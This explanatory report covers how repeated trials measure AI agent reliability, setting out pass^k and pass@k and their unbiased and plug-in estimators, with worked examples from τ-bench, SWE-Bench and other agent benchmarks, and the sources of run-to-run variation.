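# Reliability scores that require an AI agent to pass every trial, and how incidental features change them

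## Why the same agent is run several times on the same task

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it act. The model reads a request, calls tools such as a search function or a booking system, reads the results, and repeats this until it treats the task as finished. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. Many published scores are based on a single attempt per task, so they don't show users how consistently an agent succeeds. An agent that solves a task once can fail the same task on a later attempt.

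In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed the reliability score that later work has taken up most directly. The score, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the probability that k separate attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. They had customer service in mind, where a company wants the same request to end the same way every time.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic, defines most of the terms used in this report. A task is one fixed problem with defined inputs and criteria for success. A trial is one complete attempt at it. A grader is the logic that scores the trial. The guide also distinguishes what an agent writes from the outcome. An agent may write "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database now holds a reservation.

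### One airline booking

τ-bench simulates customer service at a shop and at an airline. The airline part has 50 tasks, which share a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent receives a policy document and 13 tools, six of which can change the database. A second language model plays the customer, following a written instruction that the agent never sees.

In one task, a simulated customer named Mia Li wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on 20 May, in economy, leaving no earlier than 11 in the morning. She prefers a direct flight but accepts one stop, and if there are several options she takes the cheapest. She has three bags, wants no insurance, and hopes to pay with two travel certificates. If the airline accepts only one, she prefers to use the larger and put the rest on a particular credit card. She also has instructions not to volunteer any information.

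Yao and colleagues present a successful trial by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent asks for the customer's ID and looks up her profile, which shows gold membership and certificates worth $100 and $250. She turns down the two direct flights, which leave at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m. The agent searches again and finds a 7 p.m. connection through Atlanta for $255, six dollars cheaper than the one leaving at 6 p.m. The policy allows one certificate per reservation, so the agent applies the $250 certificate and charges the remaining $5 to the card. Gold members in economy check three bags free. The agent lists the details, gets the customer's confirmation, and calls the booking tool.

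The grader then compares the final database with the one that the correct booking would produce. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the task requires. A trial passes only if both checks succeed, so an agent that books the 6 p.m. connection or charges for a bag fails. This works only if each task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote the instructions until they could find no ambiguity, and they ran every task in the shop part more than 40 times to look for tasks that almost never passed.

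The rule can still pass bad runs and fail good ones. An agent can pass by making the right change without first asking for the confirmation that the policy requires. Anthropic describes the opposite case in the benchmark's successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), where the grader failed Claude Opus 4.5 after it found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better. A grader that rejects good solutions can repeatedly fail an agent that behaves well and consistently, so a low reliability score does not always mean erratic behaviour.

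### Where the differences come from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same input gives the same text.

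Yao and colleagues ran their agents at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so Mia Li's opening message differs from trial to trial and the agent has a slightly different conversation each time. Simulated customers also make mistakes. In one shop trial, the customer accepted the agent's recommended lamp without checking its features. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed shop trials and found that four went wrong because of a typo or an ambiguity in the customer's instruction.

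Temperature 0 does not make the agent's own output repeatable either. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. The processors that run language models split such sums into pieces, and the split can change with the hardware and with the batch size, the number of requests a server handles together. These differences usually don't change which token is most probable, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*: in one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two runs then continue from different text.

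One study tested four small models at temperature 0, across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations. Much of that variation comes from the small size of the test, where each problem is worth more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared on both tests.

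Someone who rents a model over the internet can't choose the number format or the batch size. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab as saying that nearly all such services give varying output mainly because the batch size changes with server load. Engineers can force the additions into a fixed order, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% from doing so.

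The environment can also make results vary between runs. τ-bench's database always responds to the same call in the same way, but a coding agent works on a machine that can run out of time or memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that how these machines are configured can change scores by several percentage points, sometimes by more than the gap between the leading models. Terminal-Bench's developers have since recalibrated the time, processor and memory limits of their benchmark of command-line work, and the new version produces fewer timeouts and errors. Buchanan, Linderman and Re observe in *Benchmarks as Software* that test environments also drift after release as the outside software they rely on changes.

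When a language model does the grading, it is another source of variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) measures this separately. Regrading the same recorded trials three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points for two models, and complete reruns gave 1.21 and 0.70. On that benchmark, grading alone produced about as much variation as rerunning the whole test.

Repeat noise is the variation between trials of the same task when the tester has changed nothing. Testers need to separate it from the effect of changing the test. For example, the τ-bench airline policy opens with the current time, 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. If its designers had picked another year and moved every flight and booking to match, the agent's job would be the same. The date is therefore an incidental feature, meaning a feature of the test that should not affect success. The layout of a prompt is another, and statisticians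 call such features nuisance variables. A condition is one setting of the incidental features. Eight attempts at Mia Li's booking with the original dates are eight trials under one condition, so they cannot show whether the agent would do as well under a different one.

### How far apart identical runs land

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an agent's results vary when it repeats the same tasks. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems from real projects, which is graded by running automated tests on the code after the agent has edited it. The three models tested were Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of it with further training for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the programs that supply its tools and instructions.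 One was the team's own minimal nano-agent and the other was R2E-Gym. Each pairing ran at its recommended temperature and again at temperature 0, for a total of twelve configurations. Running each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks produced 60,000 trials.

The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The table gives the mean percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation between runs.

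| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairings. The spread was larger in four of them, but ten runs give too imprecise an estimate of the standard deviation to conclude much from that. The setting also reduced DeepSWE-preview's successes by more than a third, so a tester who chooses it for repeatability may measure a worse agent and still not get repeatable results.

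A standard deviation of one or two points in the total score can hide changes on individual tasks, because over 500 tasks many gains and losses cancel. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) reports that two runs of a web agent can have almost the same success rate and still disagree on a meaningful fraction of the tasks. Totals can vary even less on other tests. In *MemCode* (2026), six runs of a question-answering system at temperature 0 stayed within 0.84 points of one another, or 13 questions out of 1,540.

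When a company wants an agent for one particular job, the luck of individual runs doesn't cancel out across tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had six pairings of agent and model try to improve a program that predicts flight delays, 52 times each. They scored each result by how well it ranked late flights above punctual ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the median pairing, the scores of identical runs had a standard deviation of 0.0107. The averages of the best and worst pairings were only 0.0095 apart, so the luck of a single run mattered about as much as the choice of agent and model.

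Bjarnason and colleagues also compared repeated runs token by token to find where they first differ. For DeepSWE-preview in the nano-agent scaffold, the median first difference came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0, both within roughly the first 1% of the run. Each later token depends on everything before it, including tool results, so the runs tend to diverge further.

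Their worked example is a task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, in which the agent had to add a method to a class named Paginator. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, the first continued with a plan to "search for the Paginator class" and the second with a plan to "check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent assumed the file's location and went straight to it. It had the right file, but it inserted the method in the wrong place, broke the program's syntax and failed. In the second run, the agent searched the whole directory, examined more of the code, found the right place for the method and passed.

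The example shows how a trivial difference can grow, but it doesn't prove that the wording caused the failure. The two runs also differ in everything that came afterwards, and a third run might start like the first and still pass.

### Which differences decide success

Most differences between runs are harmless. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) looked for the harmful ones. Each of six models attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 trials, using simulated tools such as email, contacts and calendars. In one task, the agent had to find Alice's email address and tell her that a meeting had moved to 3 p.m. The tools always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

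Yagubyan compared the order in which the runs used tools by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of tools into another's, relative to the length of the longer list. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.87. The average overlap was lower, at 0.69, for the arguments, which are the values the agent passes to a tool, such as a recipient or a search phrase. The final messages to the user almost never matched word for word.

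Models were correct more often on tasks where they used similar tools across their ten runs. When tool similarity was at least 0.90, 90.2% of trials were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. Similarity in the arguments passed to the tools had no detectable relation to success. An agent might look up "Alice" in one run and "alice" in the next and still get the same record.

Part of the first result follows from the method. The rubric for a correct trial required particular tools, so skipping one lowered both consistency and success. Easy tasks may also produce consistency and success together without either causing the other. Arguments can still be important despite the second result, since the same rubric checked the ones that mattered most, such as the date of a calendar entry. In τ-bench, a wrong value often causes a trial to fail. Yao and colleagues traced 36 failures by GPT-4o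 in the shop tasks to the agent, and 55% of them involved a wrong argument or wrong information to the customer. Mia Li's agent can phrase its questions in different ways, but one wrong flight number in the call to the booking tool fails the trial.

Decisive errors also tend to come early, though well after the first stray token. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error that led to the failure occurred, at the median, 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the end, but in most of those no agent acted on it. The study had no successful runs for comparison, so it can't show how often agents recover from an early mistake, but it does suggest why a bad start so often determines the result.

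### Three scores for repeated trials

An agent's per-trial success rate on a task is the probability that one trial succeeds under stated conditions. Three common scores summarise these rates over a benchmark. Pass@1 is the average rate across tasks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, each averaged over tasks.

An agent's pass rate on single trials (pass@1) can differ widely from its chance of passing at least one of several trials, or all of them. DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, at its recommended temperature, had a pass@1 of 34.4%. With five trials per task, Bjarnason and colleagues estimated a 52.9% chance of at least one success and a 15.5% chance of five. The difference, about 37%, is the chance that five attempts at a task give a mix of passes and failures. That chance was still 27% for Devstral-2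 in the nano-agent scaffold, a much stronger pairing. In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of single trials on τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of passing all eight trials of a task, was below 25%.

One trial per task gives a rough estimate of pass@1. It gives no estimate of the other two scores for any k above 1, because an agent that passes once might succeed at that task every time or only half the time.

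## Computing the probability that every trial succeeds

Suppose an agent books Mia Li's flight correctly with probability p on each attempt, and no attempt affects another. The chance that two attempts both succeed is p × p, and the chance that k attempts all succeed is p^k, which is the task's pass^k. A benchmark's pass^k is the average of p^k over its M tasks, each with its own p. When k = 1, pass^k equals pass@1.

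A tester doesn't know p, the probability that the agent passes a single trial of a task, and so has to estimate p^k from the number of trials run, n, and the number passed, c. Two formulas are in common use. They can differ by more than ten percentage points on the same data, and only one of them is right on average.

### Counting groups of trials

Say the agent attempts Mia Li's booking five times and fails only the last attempt. To estimate the chance that three attempts all succeed, the tester can look at every group of three among the five. Of these ten groups, six include the failed attempt and four contain only passes, so the estimate is 4/10, or 0.40.

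In general, write C(a,b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero when b is larger than a. The n trials contain C(n,k) groups of size k, and C(c,k) of those groups consist entirely of passes. The estimate for the task is

C(c,k) / C(n,k)

and the benchmark's score is the average of this number over tasks. Yao and colleagues gave this formula when they introduced pass^k.

The formula works because any group of k trials, chosen before seeing the results, has probability p^k of passing every trial. If a group scores 1 when all its trials pass and 0 otherwise, its average score over many repetitions of the experiment is p^k, so the mean score over all the groups also averages p^k. The groups overlap, which makes their scores correlated, but the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the parts are correlated. The formula is therefore an unbiased estimator,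 meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value.

The argument holds only if every trial of the task has the same success rate and is independent of the others. Trials run under the same condition can meet this requirement, but the estimate then applies only to that condition. The tester also has to fix n in advance. Someone who stops testing as soon as the agent has passed a task three times in a row will overestimate its reliability on that task.

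The estimate also equals the product c/n × (c−1)/(n−1) × (c−2)/(n−2) × ..., with k factors. For the booking, this is 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.40. Software should use the product because the number of groups can become very large. With 200 trials, there are about 9 × 10^58 groups of 100.

That example comes from the formula's ancestor. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested OpenAI's Codex models on 164 hand-written programming problems. Earlier researchers had estimated pass@k by generating k programs per problem and counting the problem as solved if any of them worked, which can give a very noisy score. Chen and colleagues instead generated 200 programs per problem, with k up to 100, and computed

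1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

The fraction is the share of groups in which every trial fails, so the whole expression is the share with at least one pass. Swapping passes and failures in the fraction gives the estimator for pass^k. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one program per problem and 70.2% with 100 programs per problem.

The same formula can measure an unwanted outcome. *Leak@k* (2025) uses it to estimate the chance that at least one of k answers still reveals information that developers trained a model to forget.

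### Why the simpler formula overstates reliability

The other common formula raises the observed rate c/n to the power k. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimator because it puts the observed rate in place of the unknown p. For the booking, it gives (4/5)^3 = 0.512, while counting groups gives 0.40.

The difference between the formulas appears over many sets of five trials, though neither number is obviously wrong for a single set. If the agent's true success rate is 0.8, the true pass^3 is also 0.512. The table lists each possible result of five trials and the value each formula gives for it.

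| Passes in 5 trials | Chance of this result | Unbiased estimate of pass^3 | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 0.400 | 0.512 |
| 3 | 0.205 | 0.100 | 0.216 |
| 2 | 0.051 | 0 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 0.512 | 0.585 |

The plug-in estimate is exact when the observed pass rate equals the true one, as it does with four passes. One extra pass raises the estimate by 0.488, while one fewer lowers it by only 0.296, because the curve p^k bends upwards.

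*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains the bias by comparing the two formulas to ways of drawing trials from a pool. The unbiased formula is equivalent to drawing k different trials. The plug-in formula is equivalent to putting each trial back before drawing the next, so one successful trial can be counted more than once, as though it were new evidence each time.

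More trials per task reduce the bias. For a true rate of 0.8 and k = 3, the plug-in's average is 0.585 with five trials, 0.531 with 20 and 0.516 with 100. Adding tasks does not reduce the bias, because the plug-in overstates the score on every task whose true rate lies strictly between 0 and 1. A large benchmark with few trials per task can therefore give a score that looks precise but is several points too high. The bias also makes scores hard to compare between reports that use different numbers of trials, because the same agent tends to score higher with fewer trials per task.

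For pass@k, the plug-in estimate is too low on average rather than too high. With the same rate of 0.8 and five trials, the true pass@3 is 0.992, but the plug-in formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^3 averages 0.969. Chen and colleagues warned against this formula in 2021. Using plug-in formulas for both scores makes an agent seem more consistent than it is and less able to succeed with retries.

### Which formula published scores use

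Both formulas are used under the same name. Scorio, a software library for scoring repeated trials, uses the unbiased one. Its documentation includes a small example that is useful for checking other code. In it, two tasks have five trials each, with three passes on one and four on the other. The estimates of pass^2 are 3/10 and 6/10, so the score is 0.45. The plug-in formula would give 0.50.

*Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), a short guide for developers, defines pass^k with the plug-in formula but uses the unbiased formula for pass@k. In its example, a flight-rebooking agent handles 70% of requests correctly, so its pass^3 is 0.7^3, or 34.3%. If the 70% came from 100 trials of one task, the unbiased estimate would be 33.9%, and the choice of formula would hardly matter. If it came from seven passes in ten trials, the unbiased estimate would be 29.2%.

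Benchmarks also differ in how they compute this probability. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) introduced Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks such as refunds, insurance claims and changes to bookings. They ran each task 20 times and computed pass^20 with the plug-in estimator. The resulting scores are not the shares of tasks passed in all 20 trials, because Kimi-K3's pass^20 of 17.60% would then be 89.2 tasks, which is not a whole number.

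The plug-in has some appeal when k equals n because it gives partial credit for near misses, so a task with 19 passes in 20 gets 0.358 instead of zero. But its bias is large in this case. For a task with a true pass rate of 0.95, the true pass^20 is 0.358, while the plug-in averages 0.519. Anyone comparing a pass^20 from Thinkingbox with one from another benchmark needs to know which formula produced each.

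### Raise to the power first, then average

Averaging the success rates over the whole benchmark and then raising that average to the power k gives a different quantity, and running more trials does not shrink the difference.

Suppose an agent is tested on two benchmarks with two tasks each. On the first, it succeeds half the time on each task. On the second, it always succeeds on one task and never on the other. Pass@1 is 0.5 for both. Pass^3 is 0.125 for the first, because each task has a one in eight chance of three passes, and 0.5 for the second, because one task passes every time. Cubing the overall average would give 0.125 for both, which is wrong for the second benchmark because the agent's result on each task never varies.

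Cubing pass@1 gives the chance that the agent correctly handles three requests drawn at random. Pass^3 is the chance that it handles the same request correctly three times, so it is computed by cubing each request's success rate and then averaging. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* conflates the two. It cubes a 70% success rate across requests and interprets the result as the chance of completing three consecutive rebookings. That is right for three unrelated requests, but an agent with a 70% success rate across requests could have a pass^3 anywhere from 34.3% to 70%.

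The cubed average can never be higher than the true pass^3, and it is lower whenever tasks differ in their true success rates (task heterogeneity). So pooling the tasks usually understates pass^k, while using the plug-in for each task overstates it. The errors may roughly cancel in some tests, but a tester can't count on that.

### What the curve shows about the tasks

A tester with n trials per task can compute pass^k for every k from 1 to n and plot the results. The curve never rises as k increases, and its shape depends on how the success rates are spread across tasks. The table gives true values for four imaginary benchmarks that all have a pass@1 of 0.5.

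| Success rates of the tasks | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^8 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.004 | 0.000001 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.111 | 0.048 |
| Half at 0.9, half at 0.1 | 0.410 | 0.365 | 0.215 | 0.061 |
| Half at 1, half at 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

When all tasks are equally hard, each extra trial multiplies the score by the same factor, and the curve soon approaches zero. When tasks differ, those with low success rates contribute almost nothing after a few trials, and the curve then falls more slowly until it levels off at the share of tasks that the agent never fails. A short curve can mislead. Up to k = 3, the agent in the third row looks fairly close to one that is perfect on half the tasks, but by k = 20 its 10% failure rate has removed most of the score.

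The ratio of pass^(k+1) to pass^k is the probability that an agent will pass a randomly drawn task again after passing it k times in a row. The variance of the success rates across tasks equals pass^2 minus the square of pass@1. In the third row this is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, which equals 0.4² because every task's rate is 0.4 from the mean.

If all of τ-bench's retail tasks were equally hard for GPT-4o, its pass@1 of about 61% would imply a pass^8 of only 2%. The reported value was just under 25%, so the agent must have been highly reliable on some tasks and poor on others. On Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.50% and a pass^20 of 47.53%. If those tasks were equally hard, the true pass^20 would be about 0.03%, and the plug-in estimate, which is biased upward, would still be less than 1%. Much of Opus 5's score must therefore come from tasks that it almost never fails.

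Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, can do nearly all the Thinkingbox tasks occasionally but few of them reliably. It passed 51.70% of single trials, with a pass@20 of 89.35% and a pass^20 of 10.93%. Opus 5 leads it by 15 points on single trials and by 37 points on pass^20.

Milletarì and Kundu measured how further training changed this smaller model. Pass@1 rose in all five of Thinkingbox's business areas, by between 4 and 15 points. Pass@20 hardly changed, while estimated pass^20 rose. This suggests that the training mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, and enabled it to solve few new ones.

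### When k equals or exceeds the number of trials

If a tester runs exactly k trials per task, the unbiased estimate of pass^k for a task is 1 when every trial passes and 0 otherwise, so the benchmark's pass^k is the share of tasks that the agent passed every time. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines pass^k this way. Each model attempts each of the benchmark's 300 tasks three times. The tasks include office work across several services, questions about videos and documents, and consultations with a simulated client.

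On the 199 tasks that don't need image or video input, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 164 at least once in three trials and 140 in all three, so its results were mixed on 24. Kimi K2.5 passed 137 at least once and 74 all three times, with mixed results on 63.

When a task doesn't count towards pass^3, the model may have failed one trial or all of them. In one Claw-Eval task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, and the contact list has three people named Zhang. An agent that writes to one of them without asking which is meant scores zero. Nine of the 14 models scored zero in all three trials. Their pass^3 result on this task is the same as that of a model that passes two trials and fails the third, and only comparing it with pass@3 separates the two cases.

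Ye and colleagues describe pass^k as a floor on reliability. This is true only for the k used, because a fourth trial of each task could lower the share of tasks that pass every trial but not raise it.

No unbiased estimate of p^k exists with fewer than k trials. The expected value of any estimate based on n trials is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, so it can't equal p^k for every p when k > n. Scorio returns an error in this case. The plug-in estimate still gives a number, but it can be badly wrong.

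For this case, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, propose assuming that the tasks' success rates follow a smooth distribution and fitting its shape to the results of all the tasks together. They use either a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and whose shape is set by two parameters, a and b, or a mixture of up to four Beta distributions. For a single Beta distribution, pass^k is the product of (a+j)/(a+b+j) for j from 0 to k−1. When a and b are both 1, the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and pass^k is 1/(k+1), as in the second row of the table of imaginary benchmarks.

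Tironi and colleagues tested the method on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with 80 recorded trials per task. They estimated pass^60 from ten trials per task and compared the results with the unbiased estimate from all 80. The plug-in estimate was off by 11.95 percentage points on average, and the estimate from the fitted distribution was off by 4.89.

These were mathematics and science questions, not agent tasks. The method also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Ten passes in ten trials are likely both for a task with a rate of 1 and for one with a rate of 0.98, but their pass^60 values are 1 and about 0.30. Choosing between these rates depends on the results from the other tasks. The unbiased formula was more accurate than the fitted distribution in every comparison Tironi and colleagues made with enough trials to use it, and they recommend it whenever n is at least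 k.

### Turning graded scores into passes

All of these formulas work only if each trial is a pass or a fail, but many graders give partial credit. In Claw-Eval, a trial's score is a weighted sum of how fully the agent completed the task (80%) and how well it recovered from errors that the testers injected (20%). If the agent takes a forbidden action, the score is zero. A trial passes if it scores at least 0.75.

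The tester has to apply the threshold to each trial before combining the results. A task with trial scores of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.60 averages 0.80, which is above the threshold, but it does not count towards pass^3 because one trial failed.

Any threshold is partly arbitrary, so Ye and colleagues checked whether theirs affected the ranking of models by pass^3. They recomputed the ranking with six other thresholds and compared each result with the original using Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 when they reverse every pair.

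| Threshold | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the ranking at 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

With 14 models there are 91 pairs, so a correlation of 0.93 means that about three pairs changed order, and a correlation of 0.74 means that about 12 did. Small changes to the threshold leave the ranking mostly intact. This check compares the order of the models and gives little information about their scores, which can only fall or stay the same as the threshold rises.

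Pass^3 was also more sensitive than the average score to how the grader weighted its components. When completion and recovery counted equally, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.93 for the average score but only 0.78 for pass^3. A small change in weights moves an average slightly, but it can push a borderline trial below the threshold, and under pass^3 a single failed trial fails the whole task.

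*Leak@k* avoids choosing a threshold by averaging over all of them, which for scores between 0 and 1 gives the expected highest score among k answers. Applied to reliability, the same method gives the expected lowest score among k trials. Suppose five trials score 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60. Across the ten possible groups of three, the lowest score is 0.60 in six groups, 0.80 in three and 0.85 in one, so the average lowest score is 0.685. With a threshold of 0.75, all three trials pass in four of the ten groups, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.40.

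### Allowing some failures

Pass^k treats one failure in 16 trials the same as 16 failures. In *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed a relaxed version called G-Pass@k. It is the probability that at least a fraction τ of the k trials succeed, averaged over tasks. They round τk up if it is not a whole number.

The estimator again counts groups of k trials. C(c,j) × C(n−c,k−j) groups have exactly j passes, since the tester chooses j of the passed trials and k−j of the failed ones. The estimate is the sum of these counts over every j that meets the requirement, divided by C(n,k). For a task with three passes in five trials, there are ten possible groups of three trials, of which one has three passes, six have two and three have one. The estimated chance is therefore 0.1 for three passes, 0.7 for at least two, and 1 for at least one. The strictest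 setting, τ = 1, gives pass^k, and a τ close to zero gives pass@k.

The estimate from the count is unbiased for any n of at least k, by the same argument as for pass^k. Liu and colleagues present the count as an approximation that improves with n, which is a fair description for a single test.

Researchers ran models 48 times on each competition mathematics question and set k = 16. DeepSeek R1, a leading reasoning model at the time, had an 83.6% probability of getting at least eight of 16 attempts right. DeepSeek Distill Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's output, reached 81.2%. When all 16 attempts had to be right, R1 scored 69.5% and the smaller model 54.5%, so the gap between them grew from 2.4 to 15 percentage points.

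Liu and colleagues also define mG-Pass@k, which averages the scores for every requirement that more than half the trials pass, from nine to 16 passes when k = 16. DeepSeek R1 scored 77.6% on this measure, and the smaller model scored 69.7%. The average uses more of the data than pass^16 does, but it doesn't correspond to a single event that a user could experience.

### Deciding what counts as a trial

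The formulas give correct results only if n and c are counted correctly. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that can arise with coding agents, which is to count each unit test, a small automated check used to grade the agent's work, as a trial. If an agent writes one program that passes four of ten tests, it has failed the task, but the mistaken calculation sets n = 10 and c = 4 and gives a pass@5 of 0.976. A program that passes two of five tests has also failed its task and has the same 40% pass rate, but its pass@5 comes out as 1.000.

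Counting unit tests as trials would also make pass^k wrong. A program that passes nine of ten tests would get a pass^3 of 0.70, although the agent has made one attempt and failed it. The tests all check the same program, so their results are not independent attempts. The correct n is the number of complete attempts, and c is the number in which every required test passed.

Jiang and colleagues measured the effect mainly on simulated data, where the mistaken pass@5 was between 0.96 and 0.98 and the correct one was between 0 and 0.12. The size of that gap depends on how they built the simulation, and it doesn't show how many published scores contain the error. In a small trial with a real agent on five SWE-bench tasks, the average share of tests passed was 80%, but the agent solved only one task. Jiang and colleagues call their corrected score "reliability@k", which is easy to mistake for pass^k.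 It is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which is the same quantity as pass@k.

Dropping crashed trials can inflate the estimate. Suppose four of five trials pass and the fifth stops with an error before the grader can check it. If the tester drops that trial, n and c are both 4 and the estimate of pass^3 is 1. If the tester counts it as a failure, n is 5 and the estimate is 0.40. Dropping crashed trials would not bias the estimate if crashes were random, but long and difficult runs are more likely to run out of time or memory, and those are often the runs that would have failed anyway. Li and colleagues count errors in the model's service and in the test system as failures on Thinkingbox.

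Counting every stopped trial as a failure blames the agent for faults it may not have caused. If a provider's outages stopped 2% of trials at random, an otherwise perfect agent would have a pass^8 of about 85%. A fair compromise is to rerun trials that stopped for a reason outside the agent's control and count the rest as failures. The tester has to write that rule before seeing the results and publish the number of reruns with the score. Otherwise, the tester could easily excuse unwanted failures by finding outside causes for them.

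## Choosing the score and the number k

Twenty trials per task are enough to compute pass@1, pass@20 and pass^20, and the three scores can rank different agents first. The choice of score to report depends on what happens when an attempt fails in real use.

### What happens after a failed attempt

Pass@1 gives the share of work an agent will get right. If an airline receives 1,000 requests like those in a benchmark and gives the agent one attempt at each, a pass@1 of 60% means about 600 correct results. The estimate is the same whether the failures are spread evenly across all kinds of request or concentrated in a few. Predicting how many customers will complain requires this score and doesn't require choosing a value of k.

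Pass@k instead applies when the agent makes several attempts and a reliable check picks out a good one. Yao and colleagues had programming in mind when they linked pass@k to discovering solutions. A programmer can ask for ten versions of a function, run the unit tests on each, and keep one that passes, while the other nine cost a little money but do no harm.

Such a checker is harder to build for office work. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed trials by 12 models on Thinkingbox. About 67% looked finished, meaning that the agent had used a tool that changes records, got no error from its last tool call, and ended with a final message and no question.

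Suppose an agent succeeds at a task half the time, and an operator retries until this test accepts an attempt. Even if the test never rejects a good attempt, only about 60% of the accepted attempts will be good, because the test also accepts about 34 bad attempts for every 50 good ones. More retries don't change that percentage. The task's pass@20 is above 99.99%, but the operator can't reach that success rate with this test.

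Retrying also requires a way to undo failed attempts. Benchmarks reset the database after each trial, but an airline can't reset its bookings. In 43% of the failed trials on Thinkingbox, the agent made a change the task didn't call for, such as creating a duplicate record or altering the wrong one.

Pass^k is the right score when the same task comes up repeatedly, nobody checks the result, and one failure spoils the whole series. An agent that closes a shop's accounts every night is an example, if one bad night makes the month's figures wrong. The choice is less clear for customer service. Yao and colleagues point out that a real agent has only one chance to serve a customer, which rules out pass@k but supports pass@1 as much as pass^k. The case for pass^k depends on their further claim that a company wants identical requests to end the same way.

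Human review lowers the standard an agent has to meet. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that compares 15 agents on two benchmarks, distinguishes between augmentation, where a person reviews the agent's output, and automation, where nobody does. It treats 90% success as unacceptable for automation when the other 10% fails unpredictably. If the failures are predictable, an operator can automate the requests the agent always handles correctly and send the rest to staff. With a large k, pass^k estimates the number of requests that can be automated, and the results for individual tasks suggest which ones.

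### What k stands for

When pass^k describes a real use, k is the number of times the task will run during a period when no failure is acceptable. For a nightly job that must work every night for a month, k is 30. Published values are usually conventions. Claw-Eval uses 3, τ-bench goes up to 8 and Thinkingbox up to 20. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times and justified that number as in line with current practice.

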